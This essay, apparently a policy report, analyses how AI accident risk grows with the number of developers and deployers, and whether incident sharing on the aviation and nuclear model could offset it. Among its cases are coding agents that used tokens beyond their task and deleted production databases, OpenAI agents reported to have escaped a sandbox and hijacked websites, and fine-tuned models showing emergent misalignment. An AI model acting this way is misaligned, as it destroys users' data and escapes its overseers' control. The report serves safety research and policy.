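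If all seven careless developers had these weaker models, the total for the ten would be 3.5% instead of 20.4%. Nobody has measured h for real developers, so we don't know how much protection weaker models give.

The protection is temporary, because followers soon reach the leaders' current capabilities. Epoch AI puts the average lag for open-weight models at about four months. Suppose the careless developers reach models with an h of 10% just as the leaders move on to models with an h of 20%. The careless developers' rates rise to 3% each, the leaders' rise to 1%, and the total is 21.6%. The total would be lower if defences in the rest of the world had improved in the meantime or the followers had adopted the leaders' safeguards.

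The risk is therefore greatest when a developer takes poor precautions with a model close to the frontier. Few small companies can afford to train such a model. Of the three developers with failing grades in July 2026, only xAI has enough computing power to be on Epoch AI's list, so its carelessness may matter more than Mistral's, even though Mistral scored lower.

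## Accidents caused by those who adapt and deploy models

A developer's precautions may no longer be effective once other organisations use the model. A deployer can train the model further, connect it to systems that its developer never tested it with, or run it without anyone monitoring it. An accident can therefore begin at an organisation that has never developed its own model.

### Harmless data, weaker safeguards

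Fine-tuning is a short round of extra training that adapts a finished model to a particular job. For example, a company might fine-tune a model on past conversations with its customers. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) reported the first evidence that fine-tuning on harmless examples can weaken these refusals.

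Researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama 2 on Alpaca, a widely used public collection of instructions and helpful answers. Before and after fine-tuning, they gave each model 330 harmful instructions and had GPT-4 grade the answers for harmfulness. The share of answers with the worst grade rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama 2. Fine-tuning on a second harmless collection had a similar effect on both models.

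The models may have lost some of the effects of their earlier training, or the pressure to be helpful may have made them less likely to refuse. Mixing examples of refusals into the new data helped only partly. The best mixture lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate to 19.7%, more than three times the original figure.

Both models are now old, but the problem has persisted. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists several later studies that found it, and *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) found it in models that process sound.

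A model that obeys harmful instructions is most dangerous when someone deliberately misuses it, but weaker safeguards can also lead to accidents. Qi and colleagues imagine a company that fine-tunes a chatbot for high school students and trusts the original model's safeguards without retesting them. The chatbot might then give students harmful material that nobody intended it to produce.

### Emergent misalignment

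In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model on one narrow task can make it behave badly on unrelated subjects, an effect they called emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on computer code with security flaws, then asked it questions unrelated to programming. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model recommended violence as a way to make quick money and argued for wiping out humanity.

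The share of misaligned answers depended on the questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that it was 20% on eight questions that Betley and colleagues had selected afterwards for their interesting results, and 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance.

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment with GPT-4o and 12 open-weight models. They fine-tuned one copy of each open-weight model on insecure code and another on secure code, then had both copies complete 240 sentences. One sentence began "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". The copy of DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on secure code wrote "end the friendship", while the copy trained on insecure code described hunting the person down and shooting them. GPT-4o showed the effect again, but only two of the 12 open-weight models, both very large, showed it in both rounds of training.

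Other training data can affect smaller models. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open-weight models on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and discrimination. They left out test questions on the same subject as the training data. Their measure of change is

Δ = (r′ − r)/(1 − r)

where r is the rate of bad answers before fine-tuning and r′ is the rate afterwards. If the rate rose from 50% to 75%, Δ would be 0.5, because the model had moved halfway from its starting point to the worst possible score. The average ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B, with no clear link to size. Deception rose most consistently.

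The two newest models had the lowest misalignment scores, which may mean that the problem is shrinking. But Qwen3.8-27B has an unusual design, so the fine-tuning method may have had little effect on it. Ministral-3-14B became worse at ordinary tests, so some of its bad answers may have been mistakes rather than signs of misalignment. When Domingues and colleagues trained the models on the same questions with good answers, they found almost no misalignment.

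The exact rates of misalignment are unreliable. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, graded the same answers with different AI judges and cut-offs, and got misalignment rates from 3.7% to 12.9%. They also found that training on harmless data about unpopular tastes in art led to misaligned answers 5.88% of the time. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports much higher rates, between 26.8% and 34.5%, for models fine-tuned on medical, financial or sports data. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that the effect was fragile and that results changed with details as minor as the length of the training answers.

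Deployers may be able to avoid much of this by training for less time. In five of the seven cases where Schreiber and Goldstein's open-weight models became misaligned, stopping early would have prevented it while keeping at least 90% of what the model had learned about its task. To know when to stop, however, a deployer has to test for misalignment during training, because checking only whether the model does its job would miss the problem.

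So far, almost all the evidence for this danger comes from experiments. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, called verified examples of harm from modified models "surprisingly scarce". They thought this might be because it is hard to prove that a modification caused the harm.

### An agent with too much access

Accidents with agents are much better documented. In late April 2026, Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, a small maker of software for car rental businesses, gave a routine task to Cursor, a coding tool running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. According to SecureWorld's *When the Machine Guesses* (2026), the agent was working in a practice environment separate from the live system when a login detail didn't match. It used an access token (a kind of digital key) that it had found in an unrelated file, rather than asking for help.

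Crane, writing as lifeof_jer, described the result in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent sent one command to Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data, and within nine seconds it had deleted the live database and the backups stored with it. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reported a 30-hour outage.

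The accident happened only because the agent went beyond its task, the token it found gave it power over live data, and Railway's system let one command destroy both the data and the backups. Crane blamed "systemic failures" at the two vendors. When asked for an explanation, the agent listed the safety rules it had broken. Written rules were evidently not enough to stop it, but a token that worked only in the practice environment would have made its mistake harmless.

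A similar accident had happened in July 2025, when Jason Lemkin, a technology entrepreneur, was trying out an agent from Replit, another maker of coding tools. Fortune (2025) reported, based on Lemkin's social media posts, that the agent had deleted a live database with data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, during a freeze that was supposed to prevent any changes.

### Nobody checking the plan

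Lack of supervision played a larger part in the case of Alexey Grigorev, who runs DataTalks.Club, an online community with more than 100,000 learners. Nolan (2026) reported in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* that Grigorev was using Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to work on a new website. In an interview for Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, he said his first mistake was wanting the new site to share part of its network with his existing course platform to save money.

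Grigorev managed his systems with Terraform, a program that first lists the changes it will make to cloud services and then makes them, so a person can read the list in between. In a post that dsr12 (2026) shared on a forum as *I dropped our production database and now pay 10% more for AWS*, Grigorev wrote that he had let the agent perform both steps instead of reviewing the plan himself. The agent deleted the course platform's database and its backups, which held two and a half years of records.

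The AI Incident Database report *Claude Code deletes developers' production setup, including its database and snapshots* (2026) attributes the accident to "improper supervision". Grigorev teaches Terraform, so he was not a beginner, and he told Rootly that he knew the project so well that applying changes felt natural.

In October 2026, Landymore reported in *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show* that an agent had deleted the final cut of a Swedish reality show's next season. According to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*, the agent was unsupervised and had access to the server that held the finished work.

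Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage without any attacker. Cyera sells software for controlling agents, so it benefits if the problem looks large. But the count may also miss cases, because many companies would rather not publicise such mistakes. None of the accidents described here came close to a catastrophe, mainly because the agents had access to databases and video files rather than to systems such as power stations.

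### What companies reveal about their agents

A deployer choosing an agent often has little information about its safety. For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) looked for eight kinds of safety information about each of 30 widely used agents. They found nothing public for 135 of the 240 entries. They found no results from the company's own safety tests for 25 agents, and no information about outside testing for 23. A year earlier, in *The AI Agent Index*, Casper, Bailey and colleagues (2025) had also found little information about safety, though plenty about what agents could do.

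Even published tests may leave out the relevant danger. Only four of the 30 agents had safety documents about the agent itself. The rest had at most information about the underlying model, from which a customer couldn't learn how the agent behaves with a token that can delete a database. Many platforms for building business agents leave the choice of safeguards to the customer. Seven of the 13 business platforms had documented optional safeguards but no documented way to isolate an agent from other systems, and there was no documented way to stop four of the 30 agents.

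As with the AI Safety Index, an agent with poor disclosure may still be safe, and good disclosure doesn't prevent accidents. Grigorev was using Claude Code, the only agent with information in all eight categories.

### How many deployers count

If every deployer counts, N is probably in the hundreds of thousands or more worldwide. Williams and colleagues report that the number of organisations using Microsoft's service for customising OpenAI's models grew from about 1,000 in early 2023 to 18,000 by the end of that year. Hugging Face held more than 900,000 models, many of which seemed to be modified versions of others. These figures leave out most organisations that run an agent without modifying it. Staufer and colleagues cite a survey of 1,993 companies in which 62% were at least experimenting with agents by mid-2025.

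Most deployers could not cause a catastrophe by deleting their own data. PocketOS's accident was terrible for a small company, but far below SB 53's threshold for a catastrophe. Far fewer deployers run power grids, payment systems or hospital networks, where a similar mistake could reach that threshold.

Suppose 500,000 low-stakes deployers each have a one in 100 million chance of causing a catastrophe in a year, and 50 high-stakes deployers each have a one in 1,000 chance. If their accidents are independent, the formula gives these results:

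| Deployers | Number | Yearly chance for each | Chance of at least one catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-stakes | 500,000 | 1 in 100 million | 0.5% |
| High-stakes | 50 | 1 in 1,000 | 4.9% |
| Both groups | 500,050 | | 5.4% |

With these numbers, five more high-stakes deployers would add as much risk as another 500,000 low-stakes ones.

But the result depends on a very small probability that nobody can measure. If each low-stakes deployer instead had a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe in a year, that group alone would have a 39% chance of causing at least one a year. By the rule of three, showing that the average chance was below one in 100 million would take 300 million deployer-years without a catastrophe, or 600 years for 500,000 deployers.

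A deployer's line of business also matters less if its agent can get into other people's systems, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. An agent at a car rental company could then do as much damage as one at a bank. The number of low-stakes deployers would matter much more with highly capable models, because each one would be another place an agent could escape from.

These deployers are not independent either. Staufer and colleagues found that nearly all of the 30 agents relied on the GPT, Claude or Gemini model families. For an accident caused by a flaw in a base model, N is therefore closer to three than to 500,000, though such a flaw could affect a huge number of deployers at once.

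### Who is responsible under European law

The European Union's AI Act places most duties on providers, who develop a model or system and put it on the market, rather than on deployers, who use a system in their work. The provider of a general-purpose model must document it. If the Act classes the model as posing a systemic risk, the provider must also test it and protect it from hackers. These rules have applied since August 2025, according to *AI Act*, the European Parliament's timeline of the law.

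The EU AI Act doesn't settle who is responsible once somebody else fine-tunes a model, as Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) explains. The European Commission has tried to fill this gap with guidelines under which whoever modifies a model becomes a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission assumes this if the modification used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

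A company that doesn't know how much compute was used to train the original model, and can't estimate it, uses a substitute threshold. According to the law firm Freshfields, this is a third of 10^25 operations for models with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for others. The new provider's duties cover only the modification, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025).

Few companies will reach the threshold, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* describes such cases as exceptional. Williams and colleagues note that fine-tuning typically costs less than 1% as much as the original training. If a model was trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, the threshold for becoming a provider would be 10^25. A deployer that used 1% of the original computing power would use 3 × 10^23 operations, about 1/33 of the threshold.

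The computing power used to modify a model is a poor guide to how much the modification changes the risk. In Qi and colleagues' experiment, training a model for one pass through a harmless dataset weakened its refusals. Modifications that use little computing power can also raise capabilities. Williams and colleagues cite research on methods for improving finished models. Most of these methods raised test scores more than a fivefold increase in training would have. The Commission could still treat a dangerous modification that used little computing power as significant, since CMS's *General-purpose AI models* describes the one-third threshold as only a rule of thumb.

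Separate rules cover high-risk AI systems, a legal category that depends on what a system is for and includes safety components of certain products. Deployers of these systems must follow the provider's instructions, monitor how the system works and have competent people oversee it. Mills (2026) explains in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* that a deployer takes on a provider's duties if it puts its own brand on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or adapts another system for a high-risk purpose.

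Most of these rules will not apply until December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products not until August 2028. The European Parliament's timeline attributes the postponement partly to delays in writing technical standards. Even once they apply, the rules would probably not cover a coding agent at a company like PocketOS.

### Control at the source or duties on deployers

The case for making developers responsible is that there are few of them, they have more money and expertise, and one improvement can protect all their customers. A developer that offers fine-tuning on its own servers could test every modified model for weakened refusals before the customer uses it. Small deployers may not know how to run such tests, and often know little about how the developer trained the model. Governments would also struggle to inspect hundreds of thousands of deployers, and the cost of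 complying would burden the smallest deployers most.

The same argument applies to companies that supply other parts of an agent's environment. If Railway had kept backups where the same command couldn't delete them, those backups would have protected careless customers as well as careful ones.

But developers can't predict everything deployers will do with a model, and they lose control of an open-weight model once people download it. Making them responsible for all later changes could lead them to forbid useful modifications. A regulator with power only over developers also couldn't step in when a developer's safeguards failed and a deployer kept using the model anyway.

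Deployers choose the training data, the permissions and the amount of supervision. Grigorev could have read the plan, and the Swedish producers could have kept a copy of their show out of the agent's reach. A hospital knows better than a model's developer which mistakes would endanger its patients.

Sometimes neither the supplier of an AI system nor its customer has enough information to prevent an accident alone. Staufer and colleagues give the example of HubSpot, whose customers build agents on its platform without being able to inspect the underlying model. HubSpot can't foresee every use of those agents. These gaps in information also make it harder to decide who should pay for an accident. Williams and colleagues suggest that governments could clarify how liability law applies to companies that modify models, although they doubt this would be enough.

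They recommend voluntary guidance for both developers and the companies that modify their models, and recommend that governments that regulate developers require them to reduce the risks from later modifications. Governments should add duties for companies that modify models only where those companies can still raise the risk to an unacceptable level.

The earlier calculation supports concentrating oversight on a few deployers. Halving the accident rates of the 50 high-stakes deployers would lower the total risk from 5.4% to 3.0%, while halving those of all 500,000 low-stakes deployers would lower it only to 5.1%. Inspectors could realistically visit 50 organisations. The one-third threshold would miss most of these high-stakes deployers, because a power company can run a dangerous agent without fine-tuning anything. The European rules on high-risk systems are better suited to finding them,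 because those rules depend on how an organisation uses AI.

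## Whether sharing incidents can offset a larger number of developers

The more developers there are, the more near misses they are likely to have between them. If they tell one another what went wrong, each can learn from the others' mistakes, and the accident rate per developer, p, may fall as the number of developers, N, rises. A large industry could be as safe as a small one, but only if p falls fast enough to offset the rise in N.

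### How far the accident rate must fall

The average number of catastrophic accidents per year is N times p, so when N doubles, p has to halve just to keep the total where it was. A simple way to describe the effect of shared lessons is to assume that p falls with a power of N:

p = p₁N^(−b)

Here p₁ is the rate a lone developer would have, and b measures how much the rate falls as others join. Multiplying by N gives the total:

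Np = p₁N^(1−b)

If b is between 0 and 1, each developer becomes safer as the group grows, but the total risk still rises. The total risk stays level when b is 1 and falls only when b is above 1. If ten developers each have a 1% chance of an accident in a year, the chance of at least one accident that year is 9.6%. The table shows how that chance changes when ten more developers join.

| b | Each developer's rate with 20 developers | Chance of at least one accident in a year |
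|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 18.2% |
| 0.5 | 0.71% | 13.2% |
| 1 | 0.5% | 9.5% |
| 1.5 | 0.35% | 6.8% |

The OECD's count of language model developers rose from 9 to 47 in 27 months, doubling about every 11 months. To cancel that growth, sharing incidents would have had to halve the accident rate per developer about every 11 months, a total fall of 81% over the 27 months.

The lessons also have to reach the other developers. Suppose each developer has the same number of near misses and shares a fraction s of them. It can learn from all of its own and from a fraction s of everyone else's, so its supply of lessons is proportional to 1 + s(N − 1). If p is inversely proportional to that supply, the total risk is proportional to

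N / [1 + s(N − 1)]

If developers share all their near misses, s is 1 and the total doesn't depend on the number of developers. If they share only a tenth, going from ten developers to twenty raises the total by 31%. If they share half, the same change raises it by only 5%, so sharing doesn't have to be complete to be useful.

It is easier to show that sharing incidents reduces accidents than to show that it offsets the risk from additional developers. If a new reporting system halved each developer's accident rate, twenty developers with the system would be about as safe as ten without it. But ten developers with the system would be safer than either group, with a 4.9% chance of an accident. The system would offset the risk from the other ten only if their participation made it much more effective.

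### Aviation

In December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain on its way to Dulles airport, near Washington, after its pilots and air traffic control misunderstood each other. All 92 people on board died. According to NASA (2021), a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the same mountain. The crew told their company, which had no way to pass the warning to other airlines.

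The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) began in April 1976 to fill this gap. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can send it confidential reports of anything unsafe. The FAA pays for the system, but NASA runs it. According to AOPA, an association of pilots and aircraft owners, this separates the people who report mistakes from the people who punish them.

Reporting also protects the person who made the mistake. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, the FAA will not fine people or suspend their licences for breaking a rule if they did so unintentionally, report it within ten days and have had no violation in the previous five years. The protection doesn't cover crimes, accidents or incompetence.

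Two analysts read each report within five working days. They can phone the reporter with questions and send an alert to whoever can fix the problem. They then remove the names of the people involved and, according to NASA, the companies. They destroy the original and put the most useful reports in a public database. By the end of 2023, ASRS had received 2,068,784 reports and sent 7,436 alerts, about one for every 278 reports. ASRS can't order anyone to fix a problem, but after one alert, Los Angeles airport agreed to repaint and enlarge a faded "X" on a closed stretch of pavement.

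It is hard to say how many aviation accidents incident reporting has prevented. SKYbrary's *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)* warns against drawing statistical conclusions from the number of reports. Monthly reports rose about 22-fold, from about 400 in the system's early days to 8,841 in 2023, without a matching rise in the danger of flying.

Deaths are a better measure. By Barnett and Higgins's figures, a passenger's risk of death on an American domestic jet flight fell by about two-thirds between 1971–78 and 1979–86. If sharing incident reports had caused the whole drop, it could have offset a tripling in the number of flights. But the FAA also began requiring airliners to carry devices that warn pilots when they are about to hit the ground, and aircraft and training improved. Nobody can separate the effect of the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) from these changes.

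### Nuclear power

American nuclear companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island. They recognised that a bad accident at one company's plant would hurt them all. INPO describes its work in a chapter of the *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, which the government regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), published in May 2026.

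INPO collects reports of equipment failures and other events and sends the lessons to all its members. It also inspects their plants with teams that include staff from other companies, and gives each plant an overall score. Members must keep the results to themselves and may not use them to gain a competitive advantage. INPO thinks staff would be less frank if outsiders could read the reports. But if INPO learns that a plant has broken federal rules and the owner hasn't told the NRC, INPO makes sure the NRC finds out.

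The industry's joint insurer receives the inspection reports, which affect what each company pays for insurance. If a company ignores serious problems, INPO can go to its chief executive, then to its board, and finally suspend its membership. Every company with a licence to build or run a commercial nuclear plant in the United States belongs to INPO.

*Nuclear Plants Get High Marks* (Public Utilities Fortnightly, 1996) cites industry figures showing that unplanned automatic shutdowns fell by almost 90% between 1980 and 1995. A fall that large in the rate of catastrophic accidents per reactor would offset nearly a tenfold increase in the number of reactors. But sharing incidents may not explain the whole fall, because the NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island and owners wanted to avoid the cost of shutdowns. Shutdowns are also an imperfect measure of safety. According to an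 NRC paper, INPO's president complained in 1989 that regulators were misusing such indicators.

INPO did not prevent a dangerous lapse at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. In March 2002, when INPO had been inspecting plants for more than 20 years, workers found a hole the size of a football in the lid of the reactor vessel. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists (2011), a group that often criticises the industry, the NRC judged that this came closer to a meltdown than any other American incident since Three Mile Island.

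Sharing incidents between nuclear plants also does little good when owners know about a problem and don't fix it. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The NRC and Nuclear Power Plant Safety 2011* (2012) reviewed 15 events serious enough for the NRC to send special inspectors. Many happened because owners had tolerated known faults or had not done enough to correct them.

INPO aims to halve the number of consequential events from its 2021 level, and it admits that this is proving difficult. AI developers would need to halve the rate of accidents per developer every time their number doubled, just to keep the total from rising.

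### What AI developers have to report

AI developers now have several ways to report incidents, but few of them are designed to warn other developers.

| Arrangement | Who reports to whom | Time limit | What other developers learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Frontier developers to the state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | At most an anonymised yearly summary, from 2027 |
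| RAISE Act (New York), from January 2027 | Frontier developers to an office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | At most an anonymised yearly summary, from 2028 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers to national authorities | Usually 15 days | Nothing guaranteed |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Providers to the European Commission's AI Office | "Without undue delay" | Nothing guaranteed |
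| Frontier Model Forum | Member companies to one another | None set by law | Members can receive warnings |
| Paris Call | Signers share alerts | None | Signers should receive alerts |
| US–China channel | One government to the other | None set by law | Nothing guaranteed |

The time limits for California and New York come from SB 53, as reproduced by CounselStack, and the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). Both states give a developer only 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police, if an incident threatens imminent death or serious injury. Illinois has a similar law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

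These laws leave out most near misses, which are the events that developers most need to share. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) defines an incident as an event that did or could have caused harm, but a loss of control counts under the New York law only if it causes death, injury or a catastrophe. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that the risk of catastrophe has materially increased.

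California's law, SB 53, is almost the same. A state official told legislators in August that the Hugging Face break-in "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. SB 53 also did not cover later cases at Anthropic and Meta, or a May incident in which OpenAI's agents hijacked a German website, which the public learned about only in September, from Reuters. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* points out that nobody outside the other companies knows how often they have had such incidents without disclosing them.

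Even when an incident must be reported, other developers might not learn of it for almost a year. California exempts the reports from its public records law and sends a yearly summary to the legislature and the governor, so an incident that just missed one summary would not appear until the next. Open-weight models lag behind the leading models by four months on average, so their developers could have the dangerous capability for about eight months before any warning arrived. The summary might also be too vague to help, because the state has to combine the reports and leave out trade secrets.

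SB 53 also requires reports only about models above its computing threshold, though it encourages the same developers to report incidents with smaller models. Many of the newcomers that have raised N since 2024 may therefore not have to report anything under the law.

Pressure to change the law has grown since the break-in. OpenAI asked for a tougher version of SB 53, which it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to develop safety regulations for AI (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) advises California to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

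European reporting doesn't inform competitors any faster. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025), the purposes of the reporting rules for high-risk systems include warning authorities early and holding providers to account. Most of these rules don't apply yet, and in June 2026, according to Forkast, only nine of the 27 member states had fully appointed the authorities that will supervise the Act. The separate reporting duty for general-purpose models with systemic risk already applies.

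The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, comes closest to what INPO does with event reports. Its members have agreed to tell one another about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in their models. But membership is voluntary, and developers that haven't joined don't receive its warnings.

In November 2026, six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, promising to share alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* reports that the agreement has no deadlines and that Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign. Two months earlier, Axios reported that the United States had announced a channel with China for AI incidents. A government that received a warning through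 that channel would still have to pass it on to its country's developers.

### Why developers may keep quiet

A useful account of an AI accident may reveal how the developer trains or tests its models, and developers compete on those methods. Nuclear companies lose less by sharing accident reports, because they mostly sell the same electricity, and a plant with a better maintenance routine takes few customers from other plants.

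Lawyers may also advise companies not to disclose accidents. California's attorney general announced an investigation after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, and anything a company writes about an accident could help people sue it. ASRS protects individuals who make honest mistakes, and INPO's members try to keep its documents out of lawsuits. Full immunity for AI companies would go too far, since it would remove one of their reasons to be careful. A law could instead stop courts from using a company's incident report as evidence, while leaving the company liable for the harm. Even a legal duty to report may not be enough, as Texas A&M's failure to report an infected worker showed.

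Sharing incidents may also raise concerns under competition law. Telling a rival how an agent escaped is unlikely to hurt customers, but an agreement to delay new models until everyone has fixed the fault might look like a cartel. INPO avoids some of this risk by excluding power-market data from what it shares. AI developers could similarly leave out prices and release dates, but it would be hard to warn competitors about an unreleased model without revealing its developer's plans.

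Sharing incidents reduces risk less when some developers don't take part. Suppose sharing cuts the accident rates of eight developers from 1% to 0.5%, while two others don't take part and stay at 1%. The chance of at least one accident is then 5.8%, compared with 4.9% if all ten take part. INPO can include everyone because American nuclear plants need a licence, but nobody needs one to train an AI model. Governments can also restrict sharing. INPO says that American export controls have reduced what it can share with the World Association of Nuclear Operators, its international counterpart. Similar controls could prevent American AI companies from warning Chinese ones.

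Some warnings would help attackers too. A saboteur gains little from reading about a faded runway marking, but a detailed description of how AI agents broke out of a test could serve as instructions. Attackers already use published security fixes this way. Developers could warn one another privately and publish the details later, although each additional recipient makes a leak more likely.

Insurance might give companies a stronger reason to share incidents. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that an AI equivalent of Three Mile Island would damage the whole industry's reputation, yet each company underinvests in safety research because its rivals get part of the benefit. Trout proposes that governments require major developers to insure against catastrophes, preferably through a single insurer that the developers own jointly. This insurer could compare incidents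 across all of them and charge careless companies more, much as the nuclear industry's insurer uses INPO's reports. Trout works for a company in the AI insurance business, though it did not fund the research. Insurers would struggle to price a catastrophe that has never happened.

### Accidents that come without warning

Sharing incidents works best when many minor mistakes come before each disaster. A United Airlines crew made the same error that later killed everyone on TWA Flight 514, but survived to describe it. The Aviation Safety Reporting System now receives more than 100,000 reports a year. If the first accident of its kind is a catastrophe, nobody has an earlier case to learn from.

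Let u be the fraction of each developer's risk, p, that comes from accidents with no useful near misses beforehand. Sharing incidents can reduce only the rest. If p is 1% and u is 40%, sharing can't reduce 0.4 percentage points of the risk. To offset a doubling in the number of developers, p has to fall to 0.5%, so sharing would have to cut the other 0.6 points to 0.1, a fall of five-sixths. If u is more than half, sharing can't offset a doubling even if it prevents every accident that follows a useful near miss. Sharing could offset growth from 9 developers to 47 only if u were below about 19%.

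Nobody knows what u is for AI. The Hugging Face agents gave some warning before their attack and were not capable enough to do lasting damage. If a more capable system waited to attack until nobody could stop it, as Hubinger fears, its developer would have no near misses to report. Each new developer building such a system would then add its full share of that risk.
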